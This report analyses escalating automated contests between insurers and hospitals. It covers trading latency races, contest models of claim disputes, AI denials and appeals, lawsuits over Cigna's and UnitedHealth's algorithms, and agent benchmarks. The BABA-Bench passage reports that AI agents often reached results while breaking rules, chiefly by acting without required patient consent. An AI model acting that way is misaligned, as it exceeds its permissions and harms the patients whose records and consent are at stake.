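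The average race was worth only about £2. Market makers who keep losing such sums have to recover them by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices, so everybody who trades with them pays more. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside the races, or £53 on a £1 million trade. Investors were paying just over 3 basis points in all for liquidity, so eliminating the races would have cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

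An ordinary saver would not notice the difference, but a large fund would. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolate from nine weeks of trading in one country. Their estimate also measures what the winners take, and the firms' spending on speed could be lower. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) predicts that such spending uses up most of the gain, because each trader's improvement cancels out the others'. But because six firms are so far ahead of the rest, some of them may well be keeping a good part of the money.

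Newer evidence is less complete. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange, treats races as the leading explanation for why separate orders arrive within microseconds of each other, but could not confirm this because the exchange's public data omit failed attempts.

### Why automation still made trading cheaper

Most research has found that automated trading helped investors, and some of the best evidence comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, clerks there typed in the best available prices and could barely keep up. The exchange then automated the updates, beginning with six large stocks in January and finishing with the rest in May. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used this staggered schedule to compare stocks that already had automatic quotes with stocks that did not yet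 have them.

Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks, a sign that programs were doing more of the trading. In the largest stocks, the distance between the quoted price and the midpoint of the spread, which averaged about 5.3 basis points over 2001 to 2005, narrowed by 0.50 basis points. Market makers lost less to better-informed traders, probably because their programs could cancel an outdated offer before anyone took it. They also kept some of the savings as higher revenue. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for small companies, but most of those stocks switched together at the end, so the staggered schedule was a weaker test for them.

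The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) likewise concludes that such trading has broadly improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress.

These findings are compatible with a costly race because the studies make different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared automated quotes with quotes typed by clerks. Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market with the same market without races, and they accept that the move to computers made trading cheaper overall. Most of that saving had arrived by the mid-2000s, but firms have kept paying for speed since.

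The weather provided a more direct test. In 2011 and 2012, a few firms sent prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which was about 30% faster than the cable everyone else used. Heavy rain or snow disrupted the signal and removed their advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that trading costs fell at those times, by as much as 5.2%. Trading was still fully automated, but it cost less because no firm could consistently get prices before the others. Remedies such as batch auctions and deliberate delays are meant to have the same effect regardless of the weather.

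### A contest over a $1,000 claim

Each side of a disputed medical claim tries to build the stronger file, because an appeal that arrives a minute earlier is no more likely to succeed. Economists often analyze such contests with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*. Side 1 puts in effort *x*₁ and side 2 puts in *x*₂, which here can be pages of evidence and argument. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the pages, so for side 1 it is *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂). A page costs side 1 *c*₁ dollars and side 2 *c*₂ dollars. Side 1 therefore expects to gain

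*V* *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁

and keeps adding pages until the next one would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Side 2 does the same. At that point

*V* *x*₂ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁ and *V* *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₂

Dividing one equation by the other shows that *c*₁*x*₁ equals *c*₂*x*₂. Both sides spend the same amount of money, although the one with cheaper pages gets more of them. Solving for the rest, side 1 wins with probability *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), and each side spends

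*V* *c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)²

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute a $1,000 claim, and each page they write costs $25 in staff time. Each side writes 10 pages, spends $250 and has an even chance of winning. Together they spend $500, half the value of the claim. Now suppose software cuts the cost of a page to $6.25.

| Who has the software | Hospital's pages | Insurer's pages | Each side spends | Hospital's chance of winning | Hospital's expected gain after costs | Insurer's expected gain after costs |
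|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | $250 | 50% | $250 | $250 |
| Hospital only | 25.6 | 6.4 | $160 | 80% | $640 | $40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | $250 | 50% | $250 | $250 |

When both sides automate, they spend exactly what they spent before and produce four times as many pages. Each side uses the savings to write more, because otherwise the other side would pull ahead. Only the ratio of the two sides' costs per page affects spending, so cutting both costs by the same proportion saves nothing. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the share of the prize spent on this kind of contest does not depend on the size of the prize, so a dispute over $100,000 would also consume half its value.

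If the software adds $20 to each side's cost per dispute, each ends up with $230 instead of $250. Neither will give it up, though, because they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the traders, except that they compete on pages rather than speed. A hospital that buys the software while the insurer has none gets $620 instead of $250, and one that goes without it while the insurer has it gets $40 instead of $230.

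In the middle row of the table, only the hospital has the software, and total spending drops from $500 to $320. The insurer has less to gain from fighting a dispute it will probably lose, and the hospital needs less effort to win. Spending returns to $500 once the insurer has the software too. Someone who measured costs between the two purchases would wrongly conclude that automation had made disputes permanently cheaper.

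Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a similar view of legal work in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They argue that advanced AI will not, by default, get consumers the legal outcomes they want at a lower cost. One of their three reasons is that each party to a legal dispute has an opponent.

The result that spending stays the same depends on the example's assumption that a side's last page costs as much as its first. This assumption fits software better than people, because an employee who has already spent a day on one file has other work waiting, so each further hour costs more. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a general formula in which *N* equal rivals together spend a share (*N* − 1) / (*γN*) of the prize, where *γ* describes how steeply costs rise with effort. It is 1 when every page costs the same and 2 when total cost grows with the square of the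 number of pages. With two sides and a *γ* of 2, each would spend $125 on the $1,000 claim. If software then made every page cost the same, spending would double to $250 each. Automation could therefore raise spending on each dispute even though it makes the work cheaper.

The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews contests in which the rivals differ in strength, motivation or bargaining power. If losing would also oblige the insurer to pay similar claims, the dispute might be worth $3,000 to the insurer and $1,000 to the hospital. Even with equal access to software and equal costs, the insurer would then spend $562.50 and the hospital $187.50, and the hospital would win a quarter of the time.

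### When an appeal is worth filing

The analysis so far assumes that both sides have decided to fight. In practice, most denials are never appealed, so the decision to file an appeal matters at least as much as the effort put into it.

An appeal is worth filing if the amount at stake exceeds the cost of the appeal divided by the chance of winning. With a 50% chance, an appeal that costs $50 to prepare is worth filing only for amounts above $100, while one that costs $1 is worth filing for amounts above $2. At the success rate of about one in three that KFF found for marketplace appeals in 2024, those thresholds would be roughly $150 and $3.

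Suppose a hospital has 1,000 denied claims, of which 200 are for more than $100 and 950 are for more than $2. If each appeal has a 50% chance of succeeding, cutting the cost of an appeal from $50 to $1 raises the number worth filing from 200 to 950.

Cheap filing also makes weak appeals worthwhile. With a 1% chance of success, a $50 appeal is worth filing only if more than $5,000 is at stake, but a $1 appeal is worth filing for anything above $100. The success rate should then fall as the number of appeals rises, even if reviewers judge every case as they did before.

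The insurer faces the same calculation. If answering an appeal takes $30 of staff time and the insurer wins half of them, defending a denial is worthwhile only when the claim exceeds $60. It would do better to pay smaller claims at once. But a hospital that noticed this would appeal every small denial, justified or not, because it could expect to win them all. The insurer can avoid this by automating its answers, so cheap filing by the hospital gives the insurer a strong reason to buy software too. A filing fee raises the amount at which an appeal becomes worthwhile for the hospital.

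These thresholds assume that people file whenever it pays. Many patients do not know that they can appeal or are too ill to try, and a hospital may choose not to appeal to stay on good terms with an insurer. Cheaper software will not remove those reasons, so the actual increase in filings could be much smaller than the calculated one.

### Whether the better case wins

In Tullock's model, the chance of winning depends only on the number of pages, whether the hospital's claim is sound or fraudulent. This is the model's most serious omission for claims and appeals, since a review is meant to determine whether the insurer should pay.

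Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, modeled lawsuits whose outcomes depend on the defendant's true fault and each side's effort. They judged the results by how closely the plaintiff's success matched the defendant's fault and by how much both sides spent in total. Both measures depended on how decisive effort was compared with the truth.

Suppose the hospital in the $1,000 example is in the right, and this makes each of its pages four times as persuasive as one of the insurer's. At equal costs the hospital wins 80% of the time, as it did when its pages cost a quarter as much as the insurer's. If only the insurer then gets software that cuts its costs to a quarter, the hospital's chance falls to 50%, which cancels the advantage of being right. If both have the software, the chance returns to 80%. The danger to justice in this version comes from unequal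 access to automation, and patients who appeal on their own are the most likely to lack it.

The example still assumes that each added page makes a side more persuasive. A real reviewer may stop reading, or may need only one document. In the hypothetical ear surgery case, a hearing test that the insurer's agent had not yet seen settled the dispute, and another 30 pages would have added nothing. Spending that uncovers such a document is useful because it makes the decision more accurate. The model counts this spending as waste too, so it overstates how much is wasted in disputes where the file was incomplete.

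Win rates can also be a misleading measure of who is ahead, even when neither side has the better case. *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2013) examines two rivals, one of whom knows more about what the prize is worth. Both spend the same on average, but the better-informed side wins less than half the time. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be worth $400 or $1,600, and only one side knows which. The informed side spends $75 on the small prize and $375 on the large one, while its rival spends $225 every time. The informed side wins only 44% of the contests, but it averages $325 after costs, compared with $225 for its rival, because it loses mostly when little is at stake. An insurer that loses most of its appeals could likewise be doing well financially if the ones it wins are the expensive ones.

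## Do automated denials and automated appeals feed each other?

When a hospital can appeal a denial for a dollar, the insurer has a reason to automate its responses to appeals. An insurer that can review requests for almost nothing also has a reason to review more of them, so denials and appeals could push each other up. Nobody outside the companies can observe this loop directly, because insurers publish their decisions only as yearly totals and neither side publishes what its software did. But published figures provide evidence about most of the loop's steps.

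### Who has automated what

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, 84% used AI for some operational purpose. That figure includes many uses unrelated to denials. Mello and colleagues report that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims, and 56% for some kind of review of whether patients need the care. Even these figures don't separate programs that recommend denials from those that only sort incoming documents. The survey is also two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

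There is no equally good figure for hospitals and doctors. Mello and colleagues searched vendors' websites and found an active market in tools that collect records and fill in insurers' forms. A few vendors sell to both sides and promise a shared framework for decisions. Little evidence shows how many hospitals use these products or how well they work.

Patients also have tools for disputing denials. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes Sheer Health, whose app connects to a patient's insurance account and uses both AI and staff to answer billing questions for free. Patients can pay the company to handle a dispute. GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step* describes a service where a patient uploads a photo of the denial letter, gets a free summary in plain English, and can buy an appeal packet for $5 or $20, which the patient then has to send. Counterforce Health, Fight Health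 Insurance and Claimable also help patients write appeals. Any success rate that such a company advertises is its own figure, and its customers may have stronger cases than the average patient.

These programs can improve an appeal's substance as well as its wording. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that refuses to pay for an MRI until the patient has had an X-ray. If a California regulator has already overturned a denial like that, the program can reuse the regulator's reasoning, which a patient working alone would be unlikely to find. The idea has reached the general public through Time magazine, which published *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) in November 2026.

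### Does cheaper review lead to more denials?

The loop would begin with insurers requiring approval for more kinds of care because reviews have become cheap. UnitedHealthcare's history makes this plausible. In 1999 it dropped all prior authorization, partly because it was spending millions of dollars to review requests that it nearly always approved. It brought the practice back in the 2000s as medical costs rose. If software does the reviewing, the cost of reviewing routine requests is no longer much of a reason to drop the requirement.

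So far private insurers have not behaved this way. Medicare Advantage plans received as many requests per person in 2024 as in 2019. *Health Insurers Pare Back Some Prior-Approval Requirements* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that major insurers have since removed about 11% of the approvals they required in 2024. Their trade associations estimate that this means 6.5 million fewer requests, other things being equal. That estimate is the industry's own, and the insurers were under pressure from the Trump administration, so the cuts are weak evidence of what they would do if left alone.

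Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has moved the other way. KFF counts about 217,000 prior authorization reviews there in 2021 and 628,000 in 2024, though the 2024 figure is still only about two for every 100 people enrolled. By regulation, the government had added to the services that need prior authorization, and in 2026 it began a trial of AI review. There is no sign that appeals provoked this expansion.

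The next step in the feedback loop would be for more review to lead to more denials. Medicare Advantage plans denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, which shows little trend. On the federal marketplace, KFF found that the share of in-network claims denied in 2024 was similar to previous years.

A federal rule required many insurers to publish their 2025 prior authorization figures by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) combines the figures for the largest insurers. They exclude drugs, and the overturn rates cover ordinary requests only.

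| Type of plan | Ordinary requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Median time to answer an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% | 1 day |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% | 0.9 days |

KFF put the Medicare Advantage denial rate at 7.7% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, but it calculated the two figures differently, so the rate probably did not rise that much. The 2024 figure is a share of all requests. For 2025, most insurers published only percentages, so KFF weighted each company by its number of members. Companies that receive few requests per member and deny many of them count more heavily under this method. In 2024, for example, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana denied 5.8%, and Humana received 2.2 times as many per member. If the two had the same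 number of members, their average would be 9.3% weighted by members but 8.0% weighted by requests. The apparent fall in the overturn rate, from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, is no more reliable.

UnitedHealth denied 17% of ordinary requests in 2025. It had been dropping approval requirements for routine services, so this figure does not prove that it became stricter either.

The best evidence that automation raised denials concerns care in nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals after a hospital stay. According to the insurance broker NFP, a Senate committee report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of such care at the largest insurers. A later report by the federal health department's inspector general examined requests from June 2024. Some large insurers denied more than 70% of requests for certain kinds of rehabilitation and long-term hospital care,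 according to news coverage of the report reposted by puresource-news. The average for all services doesn't show these high rates, because most requests are for other kinds of care. However, high denial rates alone don't show that automation was the cause, and insurers also had financial reasons to limit expensive stays.

### Do cheaper appeals lead to more appeals and stricter rules?

Medicare Advantage appeals rose from about 370,000 in 2023 to about 470,000 in 2024, based on multiplying KFF's published rates. But denials grew at about the same rate, so the share of denials appealed barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.5%. If cheap drafting tools were already leading people to appeal more often, that share should have risen.

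The 2025 figures do not settle the matter, because the federal rule does not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. Some published the number anyway. Bloomberg analyzed the largest Medicare Advantage contracts of Humana, UnitedHealth and Aetna, which together denied 750,000 ordinary requests in 2025. Patients and doctors appealed 6% of these denials, and more than half of the appeals succeeded. Because the analysis covers only one contract per company, it is not evidence that the appeal rate fell from 11.5%.

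Appeals appear much more common in surveys than in marketplace data. Unell cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% reported a denial in their family during the past year and about half of that group appealed. On the federal marketplace, people appeal about three of every 1,000 denied claims. Both figures can be accurate because people remember the denials that cost them money, while the marketplace total includes duplicate claims and forms with missing information, which the doctor's office may correct and resubmit. Only 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for in-network denials were that the care was medically unnecessary, and 25% were administrative. A letter about the patient's condition doesn't help when a claim was denied because it was filed twice.

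There are no usable data on the last step, in which more appeals lead to stricter rules. Testing it would require dated records of each insurer's rule changes, matched to the appeals it received before each change. The publicly available rule changes mostly remove requirements.

The branching ratio used earlier for trading gives a rough idea of how strong this last step would have to be for the loop to grow without limit. In 2024 each Medicare Advantage denial led to about 0.115 appeals, so each appeal would have to provoke about nine further denials (9 × 0.115 is just over 1), which seems unlikely. If people appealed half of all denials, two further denials per appeal would be enough. The low appeal rate is bad for patients with good cases, but it also makes a runaway loop much less likely at present, and cheap appeal tools would raise that rate.

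### What an overturn rate can tell us

People often mistake the overturn rate for the share of all denials that were wrong. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, for example, the plaintiffs allege that the company reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed (Zachary, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, 2026). Coconote's *AI-driven Insurance Denials Overview* (2025), a set of notes on a news article, presents this as an allegation that the software has a "90% error rate".

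Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed about 115, and the insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22. Nobody reexamined the other 885. Even if every appeal decision was right, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 were justified, to 98%, if none were.

The truth is probably well inside that range. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the denials they accept are more likely to be justified. But some patients with good cases never appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the appeal may have supplied a document missing from the original request, in which case the denial may have been correct based on the original file.

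Procedure affects the overturn rate as well. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen with Medicaid or marketplace plans. The federal inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans therefore review appeals more carefully, which may help explain why they reverse more denials. A high overturn rate can thus mean that the appeal process is working. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%, but these rates alone are not enough to determine which insurer's initial decisions were wrong more often.

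To learn the error rate, independent physicians would have to re-examine a random sample of all denials, including the ones nobody appealed.

### When software learns from past denials

Mello and colleagues published a fuller version of their argument in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They drew on published research about how insurers and hospitals use AI and on their own ethics assessments of hospital tools at Stanford Health Care, and did not run an experiment.

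Mello and colleagues see benefits in automation. Instant approval of obvious requests would leave people more time for the rest. Software could also improve the requests. Insurers cannot see the full medical record and depend on summaries, which office staff without clinical training often prepare. Software can find the relevant test result and attach it. It can also make appeals easier, which Mello and colleagues think would discourage improper denials as well as correct them. An insurer that expects an appeal has less to gain from a weak denial, so more appeals would lead to fewer denials and counteract the feedback loop.

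The main warning is that a model trained on past decisions can learn to repeat wrongful denials. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment 100 times and only five patients appeal, its records will still contain 95 wrongful denials even if all five win. A model trained on those records will treat the 95 denials as correct and recommend refusing the treatment again.

Something similar can happen on the hospital's side. Some tools use an insurer's past rulings to predict which appeals will succeed. If an insurer rejects nearly every appeal for a certain treatment, the tool will recommend against appealing, even when the hospital is right. Mello and colleagues point out that this rewards the insurer for continuing to deny. The result would be harsher decisions and fewer appeals, so the number of disputes alone would not reveal the escalation.

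The risk that automated denials and automated appeals feed each other is well reasoned but has not been measured. Public data do not show whether AI has made insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of unfair criticism but "haven’t shared the information that would validate their claims".

### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits may eventually produce some of that information. Both concern what the human reviewer actually does when software has already examined the case.

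Cigna used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's physicians used it to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful review. The best-known allegation, which appears in Coconote's notes, is that Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That would total 100 hours of physicians' time. If the allegation is accurate, physicians were formally responsible for every denial but could hardly have read any of the files.

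At the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims were for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the members' interest. Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs revise them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

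Cigna has had some success in narrowing the case. The judge accepted a Cigna physician's affidavit that PxDx had not denied the treatment of three plaintiffs, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A fourth plaintiff left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, leaving two named plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed later that month. Both sides were still gathering evidence and had agreed to coordinate the questioning of witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

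The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023 and concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses to forecast what care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company relied on it instead of physicians to cut off coverage, which UnitedHealth denies. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but cannot deny it. Cases they cannot approve go to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's information individually. The company calls nH Predict a planning tool. A spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that it is a guide and that coverage decisions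 follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may sign every denial while the program's forecast influences which cases the coordinators send on and what the physician expects to find. The plaintiffs therefore asked for documents about how the company designed nH Predict and how it paid and disciplined its employees. These could show whether staff were free to disagree with the forecast. UnitedHealth objected that the requests were irrelevant or too broad. On March 9, 2026, the court granted six of the seven categories of requests in full or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

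The judge dismissed all claims except those based on contract, because federal Medicare law overrides the others. The remaining legal question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether either company's reviewers did their job.

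### Medicare's trial of AI review

On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR, covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for pain. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies carry out the reviews, and CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

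*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who for years had driven two and a half hours each way, every quarter, for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He returned about a month later for the injection, bringing his total driving time to ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. Doctors and patients in the Medicare trial have called it "horrendous".

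Federal officials answer that prior authorization reduces fraud, contains costs and protects patients from unnecessary or unsafe care. An earlier program that required approval for routine ambulance trips did save Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, but it did not depend on AI. Complaints from the first months of WISeR cannot show how often its reviewers are wrong or how much unneeded treatment they prevent.

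The payment method deserves more attention than the software. A company that earns a share of averted spending earns it on wrong denials too, unless someone reverses them. Reversals have been rare in traditional Medicare. In 2022 CMS denied about 72,000 requests, and first-level appeals overturned 1,323 of those denials, less than 2%. If the same pattern held in WISeR, the risk of losing an appeal would give a reviewing company little reason to be careful, and CMS would have to find the wrong denials itself by checking samples.

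WISeR is the clearest case of a payer using new technology to review care it previously paid for without checking first. It could also become a good test of whether automated denials and appeals feed each other. The same services continue without AI review in other states, so researchers could compare denials, appeals and later rule changes on both sides of a state line.

### How well agents do the work

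The loop would be faster if agents could handle disputes without people. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether they can. Its simulated health system had 20 pieces of office software, fictional patients, and a 1,290-document handbook of medical policies and procedures. The agents had 75 tasks, divided equally among preparing requests for a doctor's office, reviewing requests for an insurer, and coordinating care for high-risk patients. An agent passed a task only if it completed every required step and its written work met the graders' standards.

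The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 28% of the tasks overall. It passed 41% of the insurer's tasks, while the best score on the doctor's tasks was 29%, by GPT-5.5. The most common failures were errors of medical judgment, with some agents looking at the right evidence but applying the rule wrongly. The next most common failure was not finishing, with some agents saving their work but never submitting it.

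An agent reviewing for the insurer may have to defend its position in a peer-to-peer call with the doctor who wants the treatment. Claude Opus 4.7 plays the doctor. Chen and colleagues do not give a separate score for these calls.

The researchers also had one copy of GPT-5.5 work for the doctor and another for the insurer on 23 prior authorization cases. The doctor's agent had passed 30% of these cases when working alone, but with an agent on the other side, the pass rate was zero. In two cases the doctor's agent never submitted the request, and in 18 the insurer's agent did not finish the physician's part of the review. Neither agent asked for a peer-to-peer call in any of the five cases that required one.

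A score of zero overstates the failure. A case failed if either side missed a single requirement, so some patients might still have received the right answer. The disputes mostly stalled rather than turning into the endless exchange of arguments that was feared. For a patient, an unfinished request has the same effect as a denial, except that there is no denial letter to appeal.

The agents did no better with large numbers of cases. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent 25 cases in one session, it opened most of them and completed few. A company could avoid this by starting a separate session for each case, at about $1.30 per attempt with GPT-5.5. At that price, even an agent that usually fails can produce many filings that each need an answer.

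*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), another test, was published in November and included some newer models. It ran 14 models through 47 simulations based on real cases in which advocates had helped patients get care. Claude Opus 5 achieved everything the patient needed in 82% of its runs, but it did so while following the rules in only 53%. Across all models, 28% of the runs that got the right result broke a rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. The weakness was mainly in planning. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a valid sequence of steps, their pass rates rose from 30% to 91% and from 44% to 97%. A hospital or an insurer that writes out its procedures in detail might therefore get much more reliable work from agents than these averages suggest. Stronger models than any in either test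 were already on sale by December.

Neither experiment can show whether two agents would escalate. The paired agents in χ-Bench dealt with each case once and had no chance to change their approach after losing. No published experiment seems to have set an insurer's agent against a hospital's agent over many rounds and let each adjust its rules or filings in response to the other. Such a test would be fairly cheap, since Chen and colleagues spent about $30,000 on their whole project.

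## Do hospital billing software and insurer payment review drive each other?

Hospitals and insurers also fight over the price of care that both agree the patient needed. Hospitals use AI to write fuller records and find more to bill for, and insurers use software to cut the resulting bills. Each side describes its software as a response to the other's.

### From a doctor's note to a price

A doctor's note becomes a bill through codes. Diagnosis codes list the patient's conditions, and procedure codes list what the doctor did. An ordinary visit also has a level from 1 to 5, which depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Insurers pay more for higher levels.

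An insurer usually pays one price for a hospital stay, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group, a category such as stroke or cesarean birth. Many groups have higher price tiers for patients with complications. If a stroke patient's record also lists kidney disease, for example, the second diagnosis can move the stay into a higher tier.

Coding intensity is how complex patients and their care appear from the billed codes. It rises when patients are sicker, when records are more complete, or when hospitals exaggerate the complexity, which is called upcoding.

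Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $100 for a level 3 visit and $130 for level 4. A patient comes in about high blood pressure. The doctor adjusts the medicine and also checks that the patient's diabetes is under control. If the doctor writes a hurried note about only the blood pressure, the clinic can support a level 3 bill. If an AI scribe, a program that listens to the visit and drafts the note, records both conditions, the clinic can support level 4. The insurer's software may then downcode the claim, paying the level 3 price for a level 4 bill.

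| Version of the same visit | Level billed | Insurer pays | Clinic has left after any appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried note | 3 | $100 | $100 |
| Fuller note | 4 | $130 | $130 |
| Fuller note, downcoded | 4 | $100 | $100 |
| Fuller note, downcoded, clinic appeals and wins | 4 | $130 | $73 |

The prices are invented, but the appeal cost of $57.23 per claim is an estimate for 2023 from Premier, a company that works for hospitals. *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), from HFMA, the professional association for hospital finance staff, cites that estimate and reports that 70% of appealed denials are eventually overturned. At those rates, an appeal is worth filing only when more than about $82 is at stake, so the clinic doesn't contest the $30. An insurer that downcodes 10,000 such visits keeps $300,000, even if every note was accurate. If automation cut the cost of an appeal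 to $1, the clinic would gain on average by contesting the $30.

### How much AI has raised billed severity

The best independent evidence on office visits comes from the University of California San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared how billing changed between January 2023 and April 2025 for 698 physicians there who adopted AI scribes and 867 who did not. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price physicians' work and which were worth about $32 each. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit, or about $1.30, and 1.81 more units per week, or $3,044 a year.

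Most of that weekly gain of 1.81 units probably had little to do with coding. Physicians in the study averaged roughly ten visits a week, so an extra 0.04 units per visit accounts for about 0.4 of the gain. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which could account for most of the rest. The study covers one health system, where physicians chose whether to use a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra units per visit reflected more care, better records or upcoding.

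Vendors advertise much larger gains. One scribe company claims an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times the San Francisco figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites Riverside Health in Virginia, which credited its scribe with an 11% rise in physicians' work units.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. The study had no comparison group, scribes only became common towards the end of the period, and new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a billing level. In Trilliant's earlier research, level 4 visits by established patients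 had also grown across physicians' offices generally, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45% in 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems might therefore have happened without AI.

For hospital stays, the main evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that pay these bills and would benefit from lower ones. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, its data analysts Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They measured the share of stays billed in a higher price tier, using only diagnosis groups with more than one tier, and calculated what the later stays would have cost if that share had not changed. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that rise to higher-tier coding without a matching increase in care.

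The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. Wennberg and colleagues argue that something specific must have happened at the fastest-growing hospitals. Their argument is partly circular, because they picked those hospitals for their fast growth. But those hospitals started below the rest and ended above them, so they were doing more than catching up.

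The timing fits AI less well. The share at the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2% by the end of 2023, so more than half of the rise came before 2024, when Wennberg and colleagues say early adopters began using these tools more heavily. They also grouped hospitals by growth rather than by whether they used AI. The association's article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives direct but limited evidence from one hospital, whose measured complexity rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% elsewhere in its state.

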